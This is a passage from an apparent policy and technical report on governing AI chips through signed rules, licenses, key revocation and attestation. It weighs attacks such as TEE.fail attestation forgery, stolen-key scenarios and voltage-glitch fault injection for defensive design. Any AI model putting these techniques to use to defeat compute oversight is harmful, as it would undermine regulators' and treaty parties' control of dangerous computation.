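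Changing the list of signers needs the strictest approval rule on the chip. Suppose three of five signers can change a numeric setting, but four of five must approve new code. If the signer list were treated as a numeric setting, three signers could remove the other two, lower the code requirement to three and then install any code they liked.

A mistake in the list of signers could also be permanent. If an update named five signers but required six signatures for later changes, nobody could approve a correction. The chip should reject such a list, and each new signer should sign the update to prove they hold the private key that matches their listed public key.

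A chip that misses updates, perhaps because it spent two years in a warehouse, still trusts the old signers. The Update Framework requires a change of root keys to be approved under both the old list and the new one, and a device that has fallen behind goes through each intermediate list in order. A governed chip could do the same, but publishing a new list would not protect it from stolen keys from the old list until it had caught up.

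### Approval by states

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a fixed range. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a stricter arrangement for a treaty, in which a small set of major states or blocs must all sign every rule change. Smaller states could share one seat. Each release expires after a period such as three months, but a majority can extend it if the parties can't agree on a successor.

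Unanimity protects each state from rules designed to hurt it, but it also lets the signer least worried about a risk decide whether any rule addresses it. Aarne and Petrie also consider k-of-n voting, in which a change needs k of the n votes and states could have different numbers of votes. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block a change alone. Blocking a change takes n − k + 1 votes. (They give n − k, but if a change needs three of five votes, a state with two can't block it because the others still have three.)

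Without majority extension, any signer could coerce the others by threatening to withhold approval of the next release, which would stop every chip. The threat would be especially serious from a state that had secretly freed its own chips from these controls, because its refusal would disable only its rivals' chips.

But extensions can also help signers cheat. They might all approve a stricter release while some secretly extend the old one for their own data centers. One state can do this alone if an extension needs only one signature, but three must conspire if it needs three of five. Attestation would reveal chips still running the old release, though a state could claim to have lost them in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve conflicting releases, but they leave the details to future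 research.

Licenses raise the same conflict between protection from abuse and protection from theft. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that need a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If any one signature is enough, a chip stops only when every government refuses to sign, which protects its owner well from abuse. But a thief then needs only one key, and in the five-key example has a 22.6% chance each year of getting at least one.

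Dalrymple wants rules that can change perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. Officials who must meet at a vault to sign can't act that fast. Governments could give automated keys a narrow emergency power, such as lowering a cap for 72 hours, and require the full set of signatures to make the change last.

### A baseline that no one can revoke

Governments might agree on abusive rules even if every one of them had to consent. A baseline rule set, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would let owners keep doing certain computations whatever the signers later decided. It might allow any work on a small group of chips with limited outside bandwidth, or permanently allow the use of particular models that authorities had approved as safe. States might then accept majority voting more readily, since a state that lost a vote could still do whatever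 the baseline allowed. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy major states, which would not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier AI research.

The baseline is irrevocable only if code on the chip enforces it against every later update and no update can change that code. Petrie and colleagues consider this difficult. The designers would have to write the code correctly the first time, in a rule language general enough for future needs and simple enough to analyze.

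Nobody could repair a mistake in the baseline without the owners' cooperation, as with the slowed mode that Petrie and Aarne discuss. If the baseline allowed groups of 16 chips and someone found a way to link a thousand such groups, a hostile owner could let the license expire on purpose and use the flaw for as long as the chips lasted. Even without a flaw, the baseline could become too generous if better algorithms made 16 chips enough for dangerous work.

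A compromise would let the signers change the baseline only by unanimous agreement. They could then repair it, and any one of them could veto an abusive change. But a single signer could also veto a repair, and owners would have no protection against a rule that all the governments agreed on.

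## Revoking keys, chips and signers

Revocation withdraws trust from something that was once valid. For a governed chip, that could be a firmware key, a firmware version, the chip itself or one of the parties that sign rule changes. The difficulty depends mostly on who or what has to receive the revocation notice. A license server, or anyone else checking a chip remotely, can consult the authority's latest list, but a chip checking a file before running it can use only what is in its own memory and what its owner lets through.

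| What loses trust | Who must receive the news | Can an owner block it by disconnecting the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| A chip, for example after smuggling | The license server, which stops renewing | No, the chip stops when its license runs out |
| A firmware version with a bug | The chip, and the license server if licenses name a minimum version | Only until the license runs out |
| A stolen firmware key | Every chip that trusts the key | Yes |
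| A signer of rule changes | Every chip that has the signer on its list | Yes, unless an expiring license forces an update |

Chips are the easiest to revoke. Petrie notes that if an inspection finds chips missing, the regulator can simply stop issuing licenses for them.

An isolated chip cannot receive a message about a stolen key, so the authority can rely only on an expiry date the chip already enforces or on someone physically recovering the chip.

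The authority can attach revocation notices to something the owner still needs from outside, as AACS, the encryption system for Blu-ray and HD DVD movies, does with discs. A computer's disc drive checks that the player software has a license, and new discs carry a signed list of players that have lost theirs. According to AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (2012), the drive compares the list's version number with the one in its memory, checks the signature and keeps the newer list. A drive that plays only old discs never gets the newer list. A regulator could similarly attach a list of revoked keys to each license, but this fails if the owner can get licenses from a thief.

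### Spare keys in fuses

Manufacturers can prepare for a stolen firmware key by storing several public keys on the chip, each with a fuse bit that can permanently retire it. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* recommends this approach for devices without network access, but warns that the manufacturer can't add more keys later.

In the procedure from Digi, which makes embedded computers, the user installs firmware signed with a surviving key and restarts the device before burning the bit that revokes the old key. Burning the bit first would leave the device with firmware it no longer accepts.

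Most products have few spare keys. Jetson Orin, an NVIDIA module for robots and similar machines, has three, and NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* requires the device maker to fuse all three at the outset. The newer Jetson Thor has 16, of which 15 can be revoked, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. Its fuses hold one hash computed from the hashes of all 16 keys, so the extra keys take up little fuse space. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust from the CHIPS Alliance, has 4 revocation bits for elliptic-curve keys, 4 for ML-DSA keys and 32 for LMS keys. None of these figures is for a data-center GPU, and NVIDIA's brief for the H100 mentions key revocation but doesn't give the number of keys.

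AMD's Versal chips use two levels of keys to make a small number of primary keys last longer. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes three primary keys, plus 256 fuse bits that allow 255 revocations of secondary keys. If the secondary keys do the routine signing, the operator can revoke a key stolen from the signing server without using up a primary key.

### The last spare, and a thief who acts first

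On a Versal chip, the owner can revoke two of the three primary keys, but revoking the third leaves the device unable to start. Digi instead makes the last of its four keys impossible to revoke. For usage rules, a last key that nobody can revoke, kept in its own vault and used only in emergencies, seems safer. A hostile owner would never install a revocation that disables the chip, but a saboteur might trick an honest owner into installing one.

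A thief can also use the revocation fuses. Suppose the thief copies key 1 and installs their own firmware on a chip before the manufacturer reacts. If that firmware can burn any revocation bit, it can revoke keys 2 and 3. The manufacturer can still sign updates with key 1, but can no longer lock the thief out.

NVIDIA's instructions for Orin suggest a remedy. The file that retires key 1 must be signed with key 2 or key 3, and the file that retires key 2 must be signed with key 3. If unchangeable boot code enforces that order, a thief with only key 1 can't retire any key. A thief with the last key could retire all the others, which is another reason to keep it in a separate vault.

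### Recovering from a stolen license key

Suppose a thief copies the regulator's license key on March 1 and the regulator finds out on April 1. The regulator can create a new key pair in minutes. The chips must then stop accepting the old key, and whether they can depends on where they get the public key:

| Source of the public key | Chips with willing owners | Chips with unwilling owners |
|---|---|---|
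| The firmware file | Recoverable remotely, by a signed update | Not recoverable remotely |
| Fixed circuitry | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A certificate that a root key renews each month | Recoverable remotely, with the next certificate | Recoverable without contact, when the stolen key's certificate expires |

In Petrie's 2024 design, the manufacturer can release firmware with a new public key, and willing owners can install it within days. An unwilling owner keeps the old firmware and runs the chip with forged licenses. License expiry doesn't help because whoever stole the old key can sign a new license whenever one expires. If the owners of 2% of a million chips refuse the update, 20,000 chips stay outside the regulator's control.

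*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a hardwired key, which can't be replaced if it is stolen. After a theft, the regulator could keep signing so that honest customers' chips continue to run, but it could no longer stop any chip in the batch that uses that key. If the chips required signatures from several parties, the regulator would keep control after the theft of one key, so this requirement matters more here than in a design with replaceable keys.

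Only the expiring certificate recovers a hostile owner's isolated chips. In the earlier example, this happens within 27 days, provided the chip's clock is reliable and the thief doesn't also have the root key.

Nonces slow the thief's customers down but don't stop them. A thief who sold forged licenses would have to answer fresh requests from each chip, and investigators might trace the service. But a buyer who had a copy of the key could answer the requests inside their own data center.

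### Recovering from a stolen firmware key

A thief with the firmware key can sign firmware that has no license check, which is usually worse. How much the manufacturer can recover depends on where each chip is and what it is running:

- The manufacturer's staff can retire the key on unsold chips before shipping them.
- Willing owners whose chips still run genuine firmware can install a release signed with a spare key and then retire the stolen one. This works remotely, but only if the chip has a spare.
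- A willing owner whose chip already runs the thief's firmware can't rely on an ordinary update, because that firmware can ignore the update and report success. Recovery requires read-only code that can start a genuine update without help from the installed firmware.
- Unwilling owners can install the thief's firmware and refuse everything else. If the license check is in firmware, nobody can recover these chips remotely.

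The regulator could refuse licenses to chips that had not retired the stolen key. Honest owners would then update quickly, but a hostile owner would have one more reason to install the forged firmware.

A stolen firmware key is less dangerous if separate hardware checks licenses with its own public key, as in the off-switch design. The thief's firmware then can't make the chip run without a license, and the regulator can withhold licenses until the owner proves that the chip has retired the stolen key. That proof is useful only if the thief's firmware can't forge the chip's attestation report. Moving the license check out of firmware probably helps more than any other measure against firmware-key theft, because it is the only one that affects owners who want to keep the forged firmware.

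### Removing a signer

Under three-of-five approval, the other signers should remove a stolen key and replace it in the same update. If they only remove it, changes need signatures from three of the remaining four signers. If each signer has a 5% chance of being unavailable, as assumed earlier, the chance of deadlock rises from 0.12% to 1.4%.

Removing an unwilling signer is a political problem. If a treaty requires unanimous approval, a state can veto its own removal, even if it has leaked its key on purpose. If the state can't vote on its own removal, the others could expel it and then write rules against it. As a compromise, the treaty could let the others suspend a signer's key for a fixed period, during which they could extend existing rules but not make stricter ones.

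### Excluding a thousand chips with one broadcast

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) showed how to exclude many devices with a single message. Every device receives the same file, but the excluded ones can't decrypt it, even if their owners pool the devices' secret keys. The devices need no memory of earlier messages, so the scheme suits disc players and isolated chips.

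The authority arranges the chips as the leaves of a binary tree, in which every node above the leaves has two branches. It defines a key for each group of the form "all chips below node A, except those at or below node B", where B is below A and may be a single chip. To send a message, it encrypts the message with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately with the key of each group that should receive the message. Each encrypted copy of the fresh key is called a header.

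With eight chips, excluding chip 3 takes one header, for the group "everyone except chip 3". Excluding chips 1 and 6 takes two, one for each half of the tree. Excluding chips 1 and 3 takes three: one for chips 5 to 8, one for chip 2 and one for chip 4. In general, excluding r chips takes at most 2r − 1 headers.

The hard part is storing the keys. With 2²⁰ chips (1,048,576), each chip belongs to about four million groups. The scheme avoids storing a key for every group by deriving the keys from a much smaller set of secrets called labels:

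1. For each node A, the authority chooses a random label.
2. A one-way function turns a label into three strings: a label for the left branch, a label for the right branch and a group key for the current node.
3. Anyone with a node's label can therefore compute the labels and keys for everything below it, but nothing above it.
4. For each A above a given chip, the authority gives the chip the labels of the nodes that branch off the path from A down to the chip.

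The chip can then compute the key for "A except B" for any B that is not on its own path. If B is on the path, the group excludes the chip, which lacks the label needed to compute the key.

If A is k levels above the chip, k nodes branch off the path. A chip in a tree with 20 levels therefore stores 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 labels, plus one key for messages that exclude nobody. Naor and colleagues give the general formula, where N is the number of chips:

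½ (log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1 = 200 + 10 + 1 = 211.

At 128 bits each, these 211 secrets take up about 3.4 kilobytes. Excluding 1,000 chips requires at most 1,999 headers, or about 32 kilobytes plus short identifiers for the groups. For chips at random positions, simulations by Naor and colleagues suggest the number is about 1,250. To read the message, a chip applies the one-way function at most 20 times and decrypts one header.

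Chips in neighboring positions on the tree can be excluded together. If one buyer's 1,024 chips fill a complete branch, they count as a single exclusion. But the authority would have to assign positions by buyer before the chips left the factory, and chips that smugglers collected from many buyers would still be scattered across the tree.

### Broadcasts compared with individual licenses

An authority could broadcast a new key every month and have chips stop if they can't decrypt it. Naor and colleagues designed their scheme for media such as discs, where every player has to read the same data. A data center can easily deliver a different file to each chip:

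| | Signed license for each chip | Subset-difference broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Data for 2²⁰ chips, 1,000 of them excluded | About 100 MB of 96-byte signatures in total | At most about 32 KB of headers |
| Secrets on the chip | None | 211 |
| Can it answer a chip's own nonce? | Yes | No, everyone gets the same file |
| What an attacker learns by opening one chip | Nothing that helps forge a license | Secrets that decrypt every broadcast meant for that chip |

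Storing secrets on the chips is a serious disadvantage, because an attacker who extracts them from one approved chip can decrypt the monthly key and encrypt it again for groups that include excluded chips. A signature on the broadcast would prevent this, because the excluded chips would reject the altered file. But if chips check a signature anyway, the authority could instead sign a plain statement that every chip may run until June 30 except the 1,000 on a list. The chips would then need no secrets, and the list would take 2.5 kilobytes at 20 bits per chip number. Both kinds of broadcast need a trusted clock.

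Encryption is useful when the message contains something an excluded chip can't work without, such as the key to an encrypted AI model. An attacker who disabled a check on the chip would still lack the key. Individually signed licenses are clearly better when the goal is only to allow or stop a chip.

### AACS and the attackers' spare key

AACS used subset-difference revocation against people who owned the devices. Each disc carries a block of encrypted keys. After a compromised player is revoked, it can't read the block on newer discs, though it can still play old ones. AACS LA, the system's licensing body, gives an average of 1.28 encryptions per revoked device, close to the simulated figure.

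The scheme excluded the leaked keys as intended, but too slowly. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the first discs to exclude them came out about three months after the first player key appeared online. One reason was a contract that gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a revocation. By then SlySoft, an Antigua-based company that sold copying software, had secretly extracted a key from another player. It began using that key days before the new discs' release date, and the licensing body faced another 90-day wait.

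Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), published four months earlier, had predicted that attackers would hold keys back. It assumes that attackers break a new player every C days on average, and that the value of protecting a disc declines exponentially with a time constant of L days. The attackers do best by waiting after each revocation until enough new discs have come out, then using their next key on all of them. If both sides play well, the studios keep about C/(C + L) of the value of perfect protection. If L is 90 days, they keep 25% when C is 30 days and 80% when C is a year. CITP guessed that C would be weeks and L months, but had no good data on either.

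Regulators of AI chips would be better placed in some ways than the disc industry was. Revoking a key couldn't protect discs already in shops, but revoking a chip's license would stop all its future work. Breaking a hardware check should also take longer than finding a key in a PC program. However, a chip owner could use SlySoft's tactic, exploiting one firmware bug and saving another until the authority had fixed the first.

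The 90 days also protected honest customers. AACS allows devices to share keys, and the compromised PC players did, so revoking their keys affected everyone who used those programs. Corel, which made one of the players, warned customers that they would not be able to play high-definition discs unless they installed a free patch, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007). AACS LA said in its announcement that manufacturers could ensure that customers updated before new discs carried the revocation. A grace period for AI chips would involve the same tradeoff, because it would give both honest customers and attackers more time.

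### BlackLotus and the machines that revocation breaks

Revocation can take years even when the owners want it. BlackLotus is malware that bypasses secure boot to take control of a PC before Windows starts. The attacker needs administrator rights or physical access, and an owner has both. To block the attack, Microsoft had to revoke older boot managers, the programs that start Windows, even though they had valid Microsoft signatures.

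Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes a rollout that began on May 9, 2023, with fixes that customers had to turn on. Microsoft first blocked vulnerable boot managers one by one. In April 2024 it switched to blocking the 2011 certificate used to sign them all, which it considered more reliable. Because this also blocks boot managers that aren't vulnerable, a PC must first accept a new certificate from 2023 and install a boot manager signed with it. The update software enforces this order.

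By mid-2026, more than three years after the first fixes, Microsoft had not set a date for making the revocation compulsory, though it had promised at least six months' warning.

The revocation can disable legitimate machines. Microsoft lists virtual machines on VMware systems that fail to start afterward, HP computers that need new firmware first, and Arm-based devices on which it blocked the change because of faulty firmware. Old recovery drives stop working too. Microsoft's deployment guidance explains that servers that start other computers over a network are especially hard to update, because every computer that depends on them must accept the new certificate first. In its advice to businesses, Microsoft acknowledges it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware.

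A regulator of AI chips would have far fewer models to test, so three years is probably too pessimistic. But each failure would cost more. If a revocation permanently disabled one chip in a thousand (an invented rate) across a million chips worth $30,000 each, the loss would be $30 million.

If a Windows PC won't start after the revocation, Microsoft tells the user to turn off secure boot and reset its keys to the factory defaults. This restores trust in the old boot managers, so the PC starts but is vulnerable again. A governed chip can't have such a reset, because it would undo the revocation. An honest owner whose chip failed might therefore have to send it back to the manufacturer.

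## Secret keys inside the chip and what their theft allows

A chip that only checks signatures needs no secret, so the main off-switch design has none for an owner to extract. A chip does need a secret to send reports that a remote party can trust, or to decrypt a confidential update or AI model, and either use gives the owner something worth extracting. A serial number can't prove a chip's identity, because anyone who has seen it can repeat it. A chip with its own private key can prove its identity by signing a nonce that the authority has just generated, which nobody without the key can do. The chip can also use the key to sign a usage report or a statement of its installed firmware version.

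### From the factory to a signed report on the H100

NVIDIA built attestation into the H100 for confidential computing, which lets customers use a rented machine without its operator reading their data. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the H100 extends this protection to the GPU. Before sending the GPU anything secret, the customer uses attestation to check that it is genuine and correctly configured.

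That proof depends on a unique device key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture, as Gu and colleagues describe. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to the company's patents, only the GPU's SEC2 processor can read the private key.

The GPU signs reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, and uses the device key to sign the attestation key's certificate. When the GPU starts, it authenticates its first-stage firmware, measures certain security fuses and derives the attestation key. In DICE, an industry standard for device identity, the derivation also includes a hash of the first updatable firmware, so an update that fixes a leak in that firmware also replaces the attestation key. It's unclear from Gu and colleagues' account whether the H100's derivation includes such a hash.

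The customer's software, called the verifier, then checks the GPU:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device key, and the driver supplies three more that lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
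3. It requests a report and checks the signature with the attestation key's certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also lists a check that the report contains the right nonce, which rules out an old report.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, and downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of the hashes those versions should produce.
5. It compares the lists with the report's 64 measurement records, each of which contains the hash of one component or setting. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

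If every check succeeds, the customer can use the GPU. The driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret for the session, from which they derive 44 keys to protect the commands and data sent between them.

A regulator could run similar checks from its own computer and get an answer tied to one particular chip, but it would still depend on NVIDIA for the revocation service and the expected hashes. The measurements describe the chip's firmware and settings, not the work it has done, so usage reports would require firmware that adds a signed meter reading.

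Someone at the factory could keep a copy of the device key if a factory machine generates it and writes it into the chip. A chip that generates its own key and exports only the public half prevents this. A rival government would want to know which method the manufacturer uses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root key material for every CPU they ship, but calls the resulting threat speculative.

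### What a thief gains from each secret

The harm from a stolen key depends on how many chips share it and whether anyone can replace it:

| Secret on the chip | What a thief can do | Chips affected | How the defender recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Sign false reports in that chip's name, from any computer | One, if verifiers reject duplicates | Revoke its certificate and refuse it licenses, since nobody can replace a fused key |
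| Shared license secret | Make valid licenses | Every chip with the same secret | Replace the secret by update on willing owners' chips, if the hardware allows it |
| Session key | Read or alter some of the traffic between one host and its GPU | One, until the session ends | Reset the GPU and agree on new keys |
| Firmware decryption key | Read the firmware and search it for bugs, but not sign a changed version | Often a whole product line, because every chip receives the same file | Use a spare key for later releases and fix any bugs the thief could find |

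A stolen device key can do much more damage if the verifier checks only that a report comes from some genuine GPU. The thief can then use one key to sign reports for ten thousand machines. To prevent this, the authority must keep a list of device identities and notice when the same one appears in two places. It could still miss a thief who uses the key only in place of the original chip.

Of the secrets in the table, a shared license secret is the most dangerous. If designers used the non-cryptographic off-switch variant and gave every chip the same 10,000 secret bits, an attacker who extracted the bits from one chip could license all the others. If each chip had different bits, stolen bits would license only the chip they came from, but the authority would have to store a separate secret for every chip it licensed.

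Firmware encryption is less critical. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that NVIDIA encrypted the firmware of its T4 GPU to make it harder for attackers to look for flaws. A rule set shouldn't depend on that secrecy, especially because encryption also hides the code from treaty partners who want to audit it. The earlier V100 used AES to authenticate its firmware, so anyone who extracted the secret key could approve their own firmware.

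### Keys that disappear when the power goes off

A fuse keeps its value permanently, so a laboratory can try to read a fused key while the chip is off. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, reconstructs the key each time the chip starts by measuring small, random manufacturing differences, so the key doesn't have to be stored.

One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When a cell receives power before anyone has written to it, slight differences between its transistors push it toward 0 or 1. Most cells settle on the same value each time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. However, some cells change between starts, and even one wrong bit makes a key useless.

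The chip therefore needs error correction. In a simple method, the factory assigns 31 cells to each bit of the key. It combines the key bit with each cell's value by exclusive-or, which gives 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ, and stores the 31 results. When the chip next starts, it combines the stored results with the cells' new values by the same operation to get 31 copies of the key bit, most of them correct, and takes the majority value.

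If each cell has a 10% chance of changing and each key bit is the majority of 31 cells, a bit is wrong about 7 times in a billion. A 256-bit key then fails about once in 570,000 starts and needs 7,936 cells, or just under a kilobyte. With only 15 cells per bit, it would fail about once in 117 starts. The stored results show which cells agree with one another, but they don't reveal the key as long as the cells are not biased overall toward 0 or 1.

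A physical unclonable function (PUF) makes it harder to steal a key from a chip that is switched off. But the chip must reconstruct the key to sign a report, and the key, or values that depend on it, then pass through wires and registers. An attacker can probe these or measure the chip's power consumption to try to recover the key. Buggy firmware might also let the owner get false reports signed without learning the key. A hostile owner can keep the chip running for years while trying these attacks, which a PUF does not prevent.

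*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying individual GPUs by the timing of their memory systems. This method needs no key from the manufacturer and works on consumer cards. But a hostile owner controls the computer that reports the timings and might fake them, so the method seems better suited to helping cloud customers check which card they have rented than to enforcing usage rules.

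### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed how to steal attestation keys from server CPUs while the CPUs were using them. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area in which confidential computing takes place.

The researchers placed a device between a CPU and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. They also needed control of the operating system, which a server's owner has. The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same location always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without breaking the cipher.

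The team reported results on several systems:

- On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date, they recovered the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. They could then sign false reports on any computer for both of Intel's protection systems, SGX and the newer TDX.
- On an AMD server with Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newer Ciphertext Hiding feature was active but didn't prevent this.
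- They passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running AI software with no protection at all.
- In Secret Network, a blockchain system whose machines all share one master key, they obtained that key by attacking a single machine, which made the attack fleet-wide.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors among the affected platforms and maintains that such physical attacks are outside the scope of Intel's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats these attacks as out of scope and announces no plans to mitigate them. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption on current CPUs with a microcode update. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

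The researchers took a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a GPU's device key or forging a GPU's signature. This worked because the GPU's signature covers the GPU's own identity, firmware and settings, while the CPU's signature links that GPU to a particular virtual machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which software puts the GPU's report inside a report that the CPU signs. Someone who can forge the CPU's signature can put any genuine GPU report in that report.

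Accepting each CPU identity from only one server would make the attack more work, but probably not impractical. Ten thousand GPUs fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual developer's article, so one technician could extract 1,250 keys in about 39 eight-hour days, not counting setup.

### Other attacks on the host's report

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack published a month earlier that had recovered SGX attestation keys from Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. A third attack from 2025, Battering RAM, redirects memory accesses and can change protected data as well as read it. Intel (2025) recommends an integrity-protection mode on newer processors as an additional defense against redirection. It also advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. In the case of usage rules, the hostile owner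 controls the building and therefore that physical protection.

Attackers have also forged AMD's attestation reports with much cheaper equipment. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes BadRAM, which used parts costing under $10 to misreport a memory module's size and fake the reports. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it lets a malicious host use software alone to read and change protected memory and forge reports.

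A vendor can still release fixes for an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could run an attacker's code on its security processor. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but released mitigations in December 2025. Whether a fix is possible depends on which part is faulty.

### What the H100's threat model leaves out

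The H100's confidential mode assumes a fairly strong attacker. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker may control the host, install different GPU firmware, move the GPU to another virtual machine and intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Disabling the GPU doesn't count as a successful attack, since the host's operator can always do that. A disabled chip is also acceptable when the goal is to enforce usage rules.

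The threat model excludes opening the GPU's package to probe the connections between the processor and its memory, as "highly impractical in real-world scenarios". The TEE.fail device could reach the wires to a server CPU's memory because that memory sits on plug-in modules. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections.

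Because NVIDIA excludes that attack, the H100 protects its memory at runtime with access controls instead of encryption. An attacker who reached the internal connections would find unencrypted data, possibly including model weights. This wouldn't directly reveal the device key, which is stored in the fuses.

Usage rules can't rely on that exclusion, because an owner of ten thousand chips can send some of them to a laboratory. TEE.fail's $1,000 price doesn't show how much it would cost to extract a GPU's device key there.

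### What Blackwell and later work change

NVIDIA's Blackwell adds encryption to NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. Blackwell also supports a direct encrypted path between the CPU's protected memory and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this path works only if the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them all support it.

Servers don't necessarily use every feature the chip supports. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested eight B200 GPUs and found that traffic between the GPUs was encrypted, but data from the CPU was still encrypted in software and then passed through a shared staging area. They also describe data in the GPU's memory as encrypted, but the only boundaries they measured were communication paths, and they did not test security.

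Confidential mode slowed well-configured text generation by about 1–3% and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. Petrie and Aarne guess that a regulatory requirement would be a significant burden if it raised costs by about 5%, or by about 20% if it had high-level political support. By that standard, requiring confidential mode for all training would be a significant burden under an ordinary regulation but might be acceptable under a treaty.

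None of these improvements removes the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. The B200 server's Intel Xeon 6 processor belongs to a family on Intel's list, and a remote customer still relies on the CPU's signed report to learn which machine the GPU is protecting. Intel (2026) now offers combined attestation for a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs, and an IETF draft defines a common format for such combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both make the checks more convenient, but the combined result is no more reliable than the CPU's signature.

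Other researchers want proof that the server is in a trustworthy building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a virtual machine's report to evidence from a separate security chip in a known data center. Intel has also published a format in which a data center's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular CPU. These measures would help a customer who trusts a large cloud company, but they would not stop a hostile operator, who could sign the statement truthfully and then attach the TEE.fail device. Under a treaty, resident inspectors might sign instead, but only while the state let them stay.

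### Which rules survive a forged report

What an owner gains from a forged report depends on whether the chip enforces a rule itself or someone elsewhere relies on the report. It also matters whose signature the owner can forge:

| Function of the rule set | Owner can forge the host CPU's report | Owner can forge the GPU's report |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unsigned rules, firmware and licenses | Works | Works |
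| Refusing firmware below the fuse counter | Works | Works |
| Stopping when the license runs out | Works | Works |
| Checking a license's minimum rule version on the chip | Works | Works |
| Proving that a chip has installed release 8 | Works if the GPU signs the authority's nonce | Fails |
| Reporting how much a chip has been used | Works if the GPU signs its own meter reading | Fails |
| Proving which program ran on the chip | Fails | Fails |
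| Sending a secret model only to protected machines | Fails | Fails |

TEE.fail corresponds to the middle column. A regulator who wants to know a chip's firmware version should therefore query the GPU directly and check its identity, rather than rely on the host. This wouldn't show what the chip was computing, because evidence about the program comes mostly from the host.

Licensing still works in both columns only if the authority doesn't use reports to decide who gets a license. In the off-switch design, for example, an owner who could forge proof of an update could keep the old rules and still receive new licenses. The authority doesn't need this proof if the chip itself checks the minimum version, and it doesn't need honest usage reports to prevent owners from stockpiling licenses if the chip checks each license's expiry date against a trusted clock.

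A stolen GPU key would also help smugglers if the off-switch design used signed requests. The owner of a smuggled chip could take the key from an approved chip and use it to sign the smuggled chip's nonces. If the authority limited each identity to one chip's worth of licenses, the owner would need a separate stolen key for each smuggled chip they wanted to keep running.

An authority that discovers a forged usage report can limit the harm by refusing the next license, but a developer who has sent a secret model's decryption key to a machine with a forged report can't take the key back.

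## Physical tampering with the checks, and its cost per chip

An owner doesn't need to steal a key or forge a signature if they can make the instruction or circuit that acts on a check's result fail at the right moment. The chip then runs unsigned firmware or keeps computing without a license.

### Disturbing a chip and rewiring it

Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes an error. Chips compute reliably only within certain ranges of voltage, temperature and clock speed. A very short drop in voltage can flip a stored bit or make a processor skip an instruction. If the skipped instruction would have stopped the chip after a failed check, the chip keeps running. Attackers can also use an electromagnetic or laser pulse, which disturbs a smaller area but usually requires more elaborate equipment.

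Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, but a crash rarely does lasting harm, so the attacker can restart the chip and try again. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each takes a second, the average wait is under three hours.

Attackers can cause some faults without physical access. Many processors let software adjust their supply voltage, and *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) cites earlier attacks that misused this control. Someone could distribute such an attack as a file across a fleet of governed chips, so the hardware should reject any voltage setting outside the safe range.

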